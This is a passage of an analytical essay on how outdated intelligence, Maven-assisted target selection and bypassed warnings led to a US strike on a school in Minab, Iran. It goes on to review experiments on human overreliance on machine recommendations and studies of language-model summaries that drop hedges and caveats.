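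MIDB's long-delayed replacement, which already runs alongside it, is the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). It will automate more of the updating.

The evidence for blaming the strike on this delay is mixed. The old intelligence on Iranian targets came from both MIDB and MARS, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, an English account of CNN's report. If so, moving to a newer database did not by itself update the entries. Linking MARS to the tool that held the 2019 remark might have helped, but so might linking an older database to it.

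The DIA did not directly answer Bloomberg's questions about the mislabelled school or the delays. It said its analysts draw on all intelligence sources and work closely with the commands.

### Onto the first day's list

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. The Pentagon had to identify strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the IRGC's navy was a high priority for Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Staff entered the Minab site, still classified as an IRGC facility, into Maven with other potential targets. It came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day, according to people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

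It was not entirely clear at first what the planners had meant to hit. One person told The Washington Post (2026) that an arms depot in the same area was also a target, but did not know whether the missiles had hit the school by mistake or whether officials had taken the school for the depot. CNN reported in March that the strike was meant for the nearby IRGC facility, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

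Later reporting suggests that the building itself was the intended target. Human Rights Watch, citing the New York Times, wrote that Centcom officers created the coordinates from outdated DIA data. Bloomberg's sources describe the school site as an entry in Maven. If so, the missiles landed where officers had aimed them, as the bombs did in Belgrade.

The 1,000 or more strikes in the first 24 hours averaged one every 86 seconds. The reviews were not done at that pace, because staff had assembled the target list beforehand. But officials told Bloomberg that the order for a large opening attack shortened the time for finalising targets. Maven cut some of the work from hours to minutes, including assessing how each target served the operation's objectives.

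Most of the time saved was in deciding whether a target was worth hitting. An IRGC naval facility fitted the objectives, so the faster answer was also correct. Someone separately had to check an image or another source to confirm that the site was still a naval facility.

Israel was fighting the same war and has its own intelligence on Iran, but two Israeli officials told The Washington Post that the Israeli and U.S. militaries had not discussed or cross-checked this target.

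### The warnings that commanders bypassed

On 7 July 2026 CNN reported that senior commanders had known the intelligence was old. Its three sources said the system in which staff developed targets contained messages that some records on Iran were years out of date. Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'* quotes CNN as saying that these records "needed to be re-vetted". A senior officer had to approve any target based on them before it could go on the list. Commanders approved such targets anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

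Centcom declined to comment because of the inquiry, and a White House official said only that the inquiry was continuing and that the United States does not target civilians. Trump told Fox News a week later that old intelligence might have led to the strike but that he doubted anyone could ever say what had happened.

CNN's sources also said that analysts were trying to update the records on thousands of Iranian targets before the war began and could not finish. They started with the targets they considered most dangerous to American forces, mainly mobile targets, missile sites and aircraft, and had updated most of those before the bombing began. They left fixed sites such as the one in Minab for later.

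The fixed sites depended most on their database records, which analysts had left until last. A pilot or drone operator will usually look again at a mobile target before attacking it, but a cruise missile flies to the coordinates in the file. Putting mobile targets first is still easy to defend, because a missile launcher that has moved can kill people the same day. American databases had neglected embassies before 1999 for a similar reason.

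The commanders could have left the sites with old records off the first day's list and struck them later, when analysts might have updated the entries. The IRGC's boats were presumably a threat from the start, which was a reason to hit the piers and vessels early, but not to hit every building that an old map placed inside the base.

A warning about the age of the data is a weak safeguard because it can appear on many targets at once. If 1,000 sites carried the warning and ten of them had changed use since the last update, a commander who rejected all 1,000 would lose 990 real targets, and one who approved them all would strike the ten that had changed. The warning does not identify those ten, so it does no good until somebody looks at the sites.

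Comparing 1,000 entries with a recent image at 20 minutes each would take 333 hours, or about 33 hours for each changed site if the analysts spotted all ten. Ten analysts could finish in a little over four working days. The 25 senators noted in their July letter to the Pentagon that the administration had spent weeks planning the war (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

The commanders' best reply is that proper re-vetting takes much longer than 20 minutes. If the North Korean effort covered 3,000 targets in a year, re-vetting 1,000 Iranian sites at that rate would have taken four months. But that effort was meant to establish what each site was. Searching for playgrounds, new fences and school gates would have been a smaller task, with a good chance of catching this mistake.

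### What each reviewer could have seen

Under American procedure, several people handle a target before launch. The table shows what each person probably had in front of them. The last column is partly inference.

| Reviewer | What they had | What would have exposed the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts who reviewed the site after 2019 | Satellite images, and perhaps the 2019 remark | Nothing more, if the images were clear; they needed to change the database |
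| Centcom officers who set the coordinates | DIA's classification and images about seven years old | A closer look at those images, or an internet search |
| Lawyers | A file on an IRGC naval facility | The date of the intelligence and a current image |
| Senior commanders | The target and a warning that its information was old | An order to check it again |
| Civilian-harm specialists | Nothing, because nobody asked them | A map of the civilian buildings around the base |
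| The ships' crews who fired the missiles | Probably only coordinates and a launch time | Little that they could have checked at sea |

Of the reviewers ashore, the lawyers were the least able to catch the error. Just Security observes that a legal review based on an outdated classification would not have revealed it. The classification would also have skewed the estimate of civilian harm. An officer who believed the building was an unoccupied military facility could have estimated few or no civilian deaths, and the strike would have looked proportionate.

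Of the people in the table, only the commanders reportedly had both an explicit reason for doubt before the strike and the authority to act on it. They had reason to doubt the record, but this was not evidence that the site was a school. In target review terms, they had one ground for rejection, outdated information, and did not use it.

Target vetting, in which other intelligence agencies check a nomination and officials review any new imagery, could have brought in someone who remembered the school. Centcom vetted targets before the war, according to the Los Angeles Times, but it is unclear whether Minab was among them. Even if it was, an agency that consulted MIDB would have read the same entry.

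### Old data, software, haste or staff cuts

Everyone who has spoken about the strike, except possibly the president, accepts that the record was wrong. People disagree about why no one corrected it before launch.

Semafor's sources blamed human mistakes up and down the targeting chain rather than a rogue algorithm. This fits the evidence on how the error began. People classified the site, people overlooked or failed to record its change, and an analyst wrote a remark where no targeting officer would see it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also notes that the published reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

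Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. The one concrete example they gave was that some staff expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. That expectation is dangerous because the screen looks the same whether the software checked for old data and found none or never checked. A reader could therefore take a missing flag as evidence that the data is current when no check was made.

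Palantir disclaims responsibility for the data and its faults, and it said there was no evidence that its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that users of such tools often come to expect more than the contracts promise. So the software may have worked as Palantir intended while its users trusted a check that did not exist. After the strike, according to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, which suggests that Maven previously had no such function, or only a weaker one.

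CNN's account makes this explanation harder to assess. If the targeting system already contained warnings about old records, staff did not need Maven to produce them. Perhaps the warnings appeared in the databases but Maven did not display them, or perhaps the staff who assembled the lists never saw messages that went to senior officers for approval. Nobody has published enough to show whether either explanation is right. Just Security raised the concern in March that Maven might have given the old entry "a false aura of analytical confidence", which is possible but does not explain why commanders would approve a target that carried a warning.

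Haste has better support, since Bloomberg's and CNN's sources both describe it, though some of them may be the same people. It explains why analysts did not get to the fixed sites and why commanders did not wait for them to do so, but not why the entry stayed outdated between 2019 and 2025, when analysts reviewed the building several times without a war to prepare for.

The Biden administration increased the Pentagon's staff of civilian harm specialists after the 2021 Kabul strike. About 200 people once worked on the mission, according to ProPublica findings reported by Straight Arrow News. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut several of the teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in all. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a handful of posts. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials told Bloomberg that this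 was partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision not to involve the group in planning.

A review by these specialists was not mandatory, but it had become routine. It includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, the step closest to the question that nobody answered about Minab. The quick search of 1,000 sites would take ten people about four working days, but it would take Centcom's one remaining specialist about two months. Bloomberg's sources said it was unclear whether such a review would have raised doubts about the school. The specialists might have relied on the same no-strike list and found nothing.

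Blaming human error in the database suits Palantir and anyone at Centcom who can point to the DIA, while blaming the staff cuts suits Hegseth's critics. On the present evidence, the strike would not have happened without the outdated entry, and the last good opportunity to prevent it was the decision to go ahead despite the warnings. The second judgment rests on three anonymous sources. If they are right, a commander could have prevented the strike without a new database, more staff or better software, by refusing to put a building on the target list until someone had looked at it.

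### The inquiries

Within a week of the strike, analysts had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the standard review of whether an attack hit and damaged its intended target. Their findings indicated that the United States had struck the school, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant images and other intelligence. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a high-profile strike.

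A US official gave CNN a different account, saying the Pentagon's separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the case needed a body independent of the agencies involved in the strike. This is a reasonable argument, since the DIA would have been examining an error in its own database. But one of CNN's sources said both reviews could have gone ahead at the same time.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, had appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead the investigation. The general submitted the report in April, but it has remained with Centcom since. The US official attributed the delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. According to CNN's sources, Centcom let only a handful of officers read the interviews with those involved, although commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have learned from them.

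The legal question is whether the United States did everything feasible to verify the target, as the customary law of war requires. Just Security's analysis in March concluded that the strike was hard to reconcile with this duty, because the school was a fixed site and its change of use was visible in unclassified images. It also concluded that a war crimes prosecution was unlikely, because nobody in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school and there was no evidence that anyone had specifically warned commanders that it was misclassified.

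CNN's July report weakened part of that reasoning. Commanders who are told that a record is old know they cannot rely on it, even if nobody has told them that the site it lists as a naval facility is a school.

In September the United Nations' Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found that the United States had not met its duty to check what the building was, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It said there were reasonable grounds to conclude that this strike and another American attack on the same day were war crimes. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The Pentagon declined to comment on the findings.

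According to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff in October that they intended to hold the investigation's report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. Officially, the investigation was still going on. On 17 November, after the elections, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) were still assessing the strike's legality from the available evidence in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*. There was no sign of the report's release by early December.

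The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the investigation's final report within 30 days of the report's completion, and the Senate's draft contains similar language. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but under the House wording the 30 days would start only when the Pentagon declared it finished.

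## Experiments on people who review a machine's recommendation

Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven. Researchers use the term overreliance for following a machine more often than its accuracy justifies. The Minab strike cannot show how common overreliance is, or which displays make it worse, because nobody can rerun the review with a different screen. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer, choose what each person sees, and can count how often people accept wrong advice.

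People can rely too much on a machine by acting on a wrong recommendation, or by failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence risked the second error. The experiments below test only whether people act on wrong advice.

The opposite mistake is to reject good advice, and both mistakes have killed people. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the operators' practice of leaving the system on its automated settings made the accidents more likely. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly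 identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Random advice on whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 students and then with 423 people online. The researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously. Each of the 12 rounds had four steps:

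1. Eight aerial photographs of buildings flashed up one after another, each for 650 milliseconds. Each carried a checkmark, meaning enemies, or a tilde, meaning civilians.
2. One photograph came back without its mark. The participant said which mark it had carried and how sure they were, with no time limit.
3. A robot gave its own answer. It agreed in half of the rounds and disagreed in the other half, whatever the truth was.
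4. The participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs.

| | 135 students | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| First answer was right | 72% | 65% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answer was right when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Kept the answer when the robot agreed | 99% | 98% |

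The online participants did worse than chance after the robot contradicted them. The rates at which people changed their answers count every disagreement, including those in which the robot happened to be right. Participants also reversed about two-thirds of their decisions on whether to fire.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed 68% of the answers contradicted by a humanoid robot that talked and gestured, and 65% of those contradicted by a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box. Reviewers therefore can't assume that a label on a screen will influence them less because it is plain.

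Participants also became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was as random as its disagreement. Matching coordinates had similarly reassured staff before the Belgrade bombing.

The participants were not being foolish. The online group rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and someone who believes that an adviser is right more often than they are should switch. Nobody told them during the task which answers had been right, so the only clue was how often the robot agreed with them. If a person is right with probability *p*, the robot is right with probability *q*, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with probability

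*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

A student who is right 72% of the time agrees with a robot that answers at random in 50% of rounds, and with a robot that is right 90% of the time in 68%. Over 12 rounds, that is about six agreements versus eight, a difference too small for the student to notice. An army could notice it over thousands of cases if analysts recorded their own answers before seeing the software's.

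People who had first chosen "civilians" were less likely to change their minds than those who had first chosen "enemies", so the robot was more likely to talk people out of a strike than into one. That is reassuring, but the participants had no commander asking for more targets.

They also could not look at the mark again when the robot contradicted them. It had been on the screen for less than a second, so they had to rely on memory.

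### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn gave participants some evidence to check. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's by looking at the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, everyone did ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden.

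In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Some of those changes were corrections, so this figure measures how easily advice swayed people, not how often it misled them. People with middling familiarity with AI followed the algorithm's advice most often, 29% of the time, compared with 19% for the least familiar and 22% for the most familiar. People who had done badly in practice also followed advice more often. The most persuasive adviser was a well-tested human analyst, so people do not defer only to machines.

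The closest evidence on soldiers comes from Kahn and colleagues, who in May 2025 gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 civilians in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets followed the algorithm's wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, and the civilians did so in 9.0%.

Those percentages understate the problem in both groups, because the trials appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. The study's 1,592 civilian trials are about the number expected if 702 people each completed five easier rounds, with AI advice in 45% of the rounds. When the analysis is limited to rounds with wrong AI advice, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

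Even these figures are underestimates, since wrong advice cannot mislead someone who has already chosen the wrong answer. If both groups' first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds (77% of the time for cadets and 52% for civilians), wrong advice overturned about 11% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the civilians'. This rough estimate widens the gap between the groups.

The same way of counting also weakens the finding that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often (44.4% and 45.1% of trials). A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and then learned that the algorithm gave the same answer had no reason to change their answer, yet seems to count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

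The researchers credit the cadets' military education, which includes training with AI, for their resistance to the advice. That is plausible, but the civilians scored only 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing between two options, and people who cannot do a task have little reason to resist advice on it. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, although five rounds measure skill only roughly. The civilians also came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. About 45% of the invited cadets volunteered.

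The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers had described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made little difference to the civilians. The "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets' extra trust was misplaced in this experiment. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-placed trust, which it would be in ordinary life. Telling careful people that software has passed its tests can make them less careful, and it helps them only if the tests still apply. Lavender's 90% result may no longer have applied once officers lowered the threshold.

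People who take moral advice from a machine seem warier. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers on ethical decisions in the military, several participants who received a robot's advice questioned whether it understood morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None said they had followed the advice blindly. What people say about trust doesn't reliably predict what they do, but the difference may be real, because people can regard a machine as good at facts and bad at values. In target review, the danger would then lie in factual questions, such as whether a building is a naval base. A lawyer might accept the software's answer to that question and then weigh the harm very carefully.

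### What a confidence score changes

The aircraft experiment gave the adviser's reliability in words, once per round. A confidence score ranks individual cases, which should help a reviewer judge when to be suspicious. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* with 72 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

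Participants read eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They did 20 practice rounds and 40 real ones, and had to wait ten seconds before submitting each answer. They earned five cents for each right answer and lost two for each wrong one. After making their own prediction, some participants saw the program's prediction, some a score, some both and some neither. They then chose whether to use the program's answer.

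The score was a sentence stating how many times out of ten the program was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were accurate, so the score was a real probability, which nobody has shown to be true of the scores from SKYNET or Lavender. The experiment therefore tested scores under unusually favorable conditions.

When participants saw the program's confidence scores, they adopted its answers much more often if the score was above 80%, and seemed to trust them slightly less if it was under 60%. Without scores, they adopted its answers at about the same rate whatever the program's confidence. Their final answers were no more accurate with scores than without them.

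The reason is that participants and the program struggled with the same cases. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the program 75%, and participants were less accurate than the program at every level of its confidence. A low score was a signal to rely on their own judgment in cases where that judgment was weak. When the score was high, they usually agreed with the program already, so there was little left to correct.

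The researchers trained one version of the program without marital status, the most useful of the eight facts. Some participants could see this fact and were told that the program had been trained without it. They trusted this version no less than the full one, and their final answers were no better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one extra fact was not enough of an advantage. A reviewer who gets a low score on a target is in a similar position unless someone can provide a newer photograph or a different source, or find a person who knows the place.

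A follow-up experiment replaced the score with a bar chart that showed how much each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. The chart had no detectable effect on when people trusted the program, but only nine people saw it, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. An earlier study by Lai and Tan, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, found that explanations made people more accurate at spotting deception. Participants accepted more of the program's predictions, both right and wrong, and their accuracy rose because the program was right 87% of the time, while people working alone were right only 51% of the time. An army whose reviewers improve after it adds explanations would need to check whether they had become better at spotting errors or only more willing to agree.

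### A written explanation or the passages behind it

A generated summary resembles a written explanation more than a bar chart. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared written explanations with their sources. They recruited 80 people online to judge whether claims were true, 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers, and half were false.

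The software found the ten most relevant paragraphs in Wikipedia. A 2023 version of ChatGPT, much weaker than current models, then used them to write a short paragraph on whether the claim was true and why. It was right on 78% of the claims. Sixteen people saw each of five displays, with no time limit.

The table divides their results by whether ChatGPT was right. The last column applies the formula from the worked example of 1,000 nominations, assuming that 10% of them are wrong and that reviewers do as well as these readers did.

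| What people saw | Right when ChatGPT was right | Right when ChatGPT was wrong | Wrong share of approved nominations (10% before review) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% | 8.5% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% | 6.8% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 6.3% |
| The ten passages | 79% | 54% | 6.1% |

On average, people who read ChatGPT's explanation did about as well as people who read the passages (74% and 73%) and took 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. When the explanation was wrong, however, they did worse than people who had no help. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they were not pausing over the doubtful ones.

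If the experiment's results held for the 1,000 nominations, reviewers would let through 65 of the 100 wrong ones with the explanation and 46 with the passages. Reading the passages would take about 25 more hours, or 1.3 hours for each extra error caught. The commander would also lose 72 more sound targets, because people who worked from the passages were more likely than those who read the explanation to disagree with ChatGPT when it was right. The numbers come from trivia questions and groups of 16, so they illustrate the trade-off but do not measure it for any army.

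The people who read explanations were right 74% of the time, but ChatGPT alone was right 78% of the time. In the income experiment too, participants did not beat the program, even on the cases where its confidence was lowest. But average accuracy counts every mistake equally, and approving a strike on a school is far worse than rejecting a strike on a rocket store. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they catch the mistakes that kill civilians. The people who read explanations did not catch mistakes well, rejecting only 35% of ChatGPT's wrong answers.

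Participants who saw both ChatGPT's explanation and the passages were right on 43% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 54% for those who saw only the passages. The group with both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the passages. The groups were small, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, it is probably because the passages-only group never saw ChatGPT's verdict and had to reach their own.

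When people who saw only the explanation correctly rejected a wrong one, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself, which accounted for 41% of these rejections. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim false and then gave facts that supported it. People who also had the passages relied mainly on those to reject wrong explanations. Without the passages, a reader has almost no way to detect a wrong explanation that is consistent with itself.

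Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found much the same in a larger experiment. Their 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta, whose answers the researchers had prepared using real chatbots. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it linked to sources.

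Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made them less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. People also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers did.

This is the most encouraging result in these experiments for the design of target files, since a link takes almost no effort to add. But a link helps only if people open it and it leads to evidence for or against the answer. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants rarely clicked on links, and evaluations that found inaccurate sources and unsupported statements in the answers of AI search engines. In their own experiment, participants who saw an explanation or links were more confident and less likely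 to ask follow-up questions, whether or not the answer was correct.

### Seconds and minutes

The experiments provide less evidence about time limits than about displays. Horowitz and Kahn gave people 10 seconds in the easier rounds and 7 in the harder ones, where they also hid more of the aircraft. People changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but the effect of the shorter time can't be separated from that of the poorer view. Horowitz and Kahn considered the effect of time limits already well established and did not set out to test it.

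Si and colleagues recorded how long people took and found almost no relation between time and accuracy. People spend longer on hard claims and may still get them wrong, so this does not show that time is useless. It does suggest that extra time helps little when the screen shows no further information. Among people who saw only the explanation, those who took longer tended to do worse.

The time a reviewer needs depends on how much there is to read. Someone who knows what to look for can check three features of an aircraft in seven seconds. The ten Wikipedia passages ran to about 1,880 words, which would take nearly eight minutes to read at a normal speed of 240 words a minute. Participants finished in two and a half minutes, so they must have skimmed, probably with help from the key words the researchers had highlighted. One Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's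 names, which is enough time to read about 80 words. That would cover a short summary but not its sources.

Making people wait may help if they use the time to think before they see the machine's answer, rather than after. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which interventions that made people reason more reduced their overreliance on the machine. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that reviewers could deliberate before they receive a recommendation, or receive one only on request.

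### From the laboratory to a target file

None of these participants was a working targeting officer or intelligence analyst. The cadets came closest, and they resisted wrong advice better than civilians did. Experienced analysts might do better still, but they would also have seen the software be right many times. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more overreliance errors with automation that is consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies.

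The machines in the experiments were wrong far more often than armies claim theirs are. The advice about aircraft and drone strikes was random, and ChatGPT was wrong on 22% of the claims. If one nomination in ten is wrong, a reviewer will see many sound ones between mistakes and may stop checking. In this respect, the experiments probably underestimate overreliance in targeting.

They may also underestimate it because participants in the drone, aircraft and income experiments gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. Someone who has already said "civilians" has a position to defend. A reviewer who opens a nomination usually sees the software's conclusion before forming their own.

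The stakes were also tiny, a few cents or some course credit, though the students in the drone experiment said they took it seriously. A reviewer who knows that people will die may check more carefully. But fear may make a reviewer under threat quicker to accept that a target is hostile, as it seems to have done on the Vincennes. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

Laboratory experiments probably overstate how much seeing the evidence helps reviewers, because in most rounds the researchers had put the answer on one screen. Si and colleagues found that their search had retrieved all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. For the rest, ChatGPT was less accurate (68% against 80%), and so were the people who read the retrieved passages. The reviewers of the Minab school would also have lacked necessary evidence with any display that drew only on the official database.

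The experiments also left out the organisation's influence. Nobody counted how many targets the participants approved or told them that the software was good enough to follow without checking. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the bad decisions that follow come from the institution rather than from individual bias. The accounts of Lavender describe such an instruction. Training officers to resist wrong advice would have little effect if they were ordered to accept it.

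An army could run the missing experiment on its own staff by adding files with known mistakes to the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. It could give some reviewers the generated summary and others the underlying intelligence. It would then learn how its analysts behave with the software they use, at their normal working speed.

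## Tests of what generated summaries leave out

In the experiments, people who had only a generated explanation seldom noticed that it was wrong unless it contradicted itself. A reviewer who has only a generated summary can object only to what the software kept. Suppose an informant's handler reports that "a single untested informant said the building was used by fighters until 2019." A language model condenses this report along with forty others, and the reviewer reads "building used by fighters". The summary's words all come from the report, but it leaves out most of the reasons to refuse the target.

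| Words removed | What they told the reviewer | Ground for rejection lost |
|---|---|---|
| "a single" | Nobody else has reported this | Weak source |
| "untested" | Nobody knows whether this man's reports turn out to be true | Weak source |
| "informant said" | This is one person's claim, and a reviewer could ask how he knew | Weak source |
| "until 2019" | The fighters stopped using the building years ago | Outdated information |

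The report contains nothing about civilians, but a careful reviewer who read "until 2019" would ask who has used the building since. An officer who pictures fighters inside is also likely to expect few civilian deaths.

### Why an omission is harder to notice than an error

An error of fact is a statement that the source contradicts, such as "building used by fighters since 2019", while an omission is information the reader needed but the summary left out. *OmitEHR* (2026), a paper on software that checks hospital summaries, divides the test for an omission into two judgments: whether a sentence in the source belonged in the summary, and whether its content appears there. Summaries are meant to leave things out, so most of what they drop is not an omission in this sense.

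A reviewer can sometimes catch an error without opening the source, if it conflicts with something else they know. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial programs that listen to medical consultations and write the notes. Two of the three noted a physical examination during telephone consultations. Anyone who knows the doctor was on the phone can see that this is impossible.

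An omission can be hard to notice because it doesn't contradict anything else in the summary. Someone who reads "building used by fighters" may notice that the date is missing, since every report has one, but would need the source report to learn whether it was 2019 or last Tuesday. Missing doubt or dissent is harder to notice because many reports contain neither.

### How much doubt survives

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries that ten models had written of 200 scientific abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They checked whether the summaries turned a claim about the people in a study into a claim about a whole category of people, moved a past-tense result into the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation. The change of tense resembles what happened to the informant's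 building.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 made claims broader than the original in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in the breadth of their claims. For the medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by experts who write for doctors.

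Peters and Chin-Yee compared the wording and did not judge whether the broader claims were true, though some surely were. When they tested the newer models in March 2025, these mostly did worse than the older ones, so a newer model did not necessarily write more careful summaries.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested more directly whether summaries preserve expressions of uncertainty. Doctors write "possible pneumonia" or "cannot exclude", and the next doctor uses those words to decide whether to order a scan or start treatment. In 1,200 hospital documents, the researchers used software to mark 9,184 such phrases, each attached to a medical finding and graded on a five-level scale of certainty. Three fairly small models then summarised the documents for another clinician.

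| | Plain instruction | Told to preserve hedged statements |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that appeared in the summary | 50–55% | 59–68% |
| Of those, findings with the same level of certainty | 43–46% | 56–63% |
| Of those, findings that became definite statements | 38–42% | 24–29% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of findings that reached the reader with their original certainty, which was about 23% with the plain instruction and 33% to 42% with the better one. When the models changed a finding's certainty, they nearly always increased it.

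These figures probably overstate the loss. The software looked for particular terms, so it may have counted some faithful paraphrases as missing. In a human check, only 82% of its markings were correct. About a third of the phrases were plain negatives, such as "no evidence of", rather than expressions of doubt.

Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce inaccuracies, and the odds of an overly broad conclusion roughly doubled. Du and colleagues told models to keep hedged statements, and the models kept more of them. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an army should tell its software to keep dates, hedges and descriptions of sources instead of telling it to be accurate. One of Du's models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the right level of certainty 78% of the time when asked about a single phrase, so it could usually recognise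 the doubt that it left out of its summaries.

It is uncertain why models tend to use the stronger wording. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rate sweeping scientific statements higher than either laypeople or experts do, which may be part of the reason.

Summarizing an already condensed text can make its claims seem even more certain. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. The test covered one model and a few journals, but it is relevant here because target files consist largely of processed records, which are closer to abstracts than to full papers.

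A dropped caveat can change a decision. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which two models summarised the same earnings call by the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. One listed munitions and Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, as the main new source of growth. The other kept the caution that nobody could put a figure on Golden Dome until its design and budget were settled, along with a warning about older programmes. A third model then assessed the company's prospects. Its assessment was neutral after reading the full source or the second summary, and optimistic after reading the first. This is one case, and a model rather than a person made the assessment, but the difference did not depend on a false number in either summary.

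### Fewer errors, but still gaps

Outright errors have become rarer. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' answers about cancer research papers with experts' answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented or distorted nothing in 75 answers each, although this is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%. Two smaller models made such errors in 2 and 7 answers.

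All four models still left out information that the experts had included, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had made no errors, left out the most. Because the models tended to leave out the same things, a commander who asks a second model to confirm the first one's summary may find the same information missing from both, much as the copied databases repeated one address before the Belgrade bombing.

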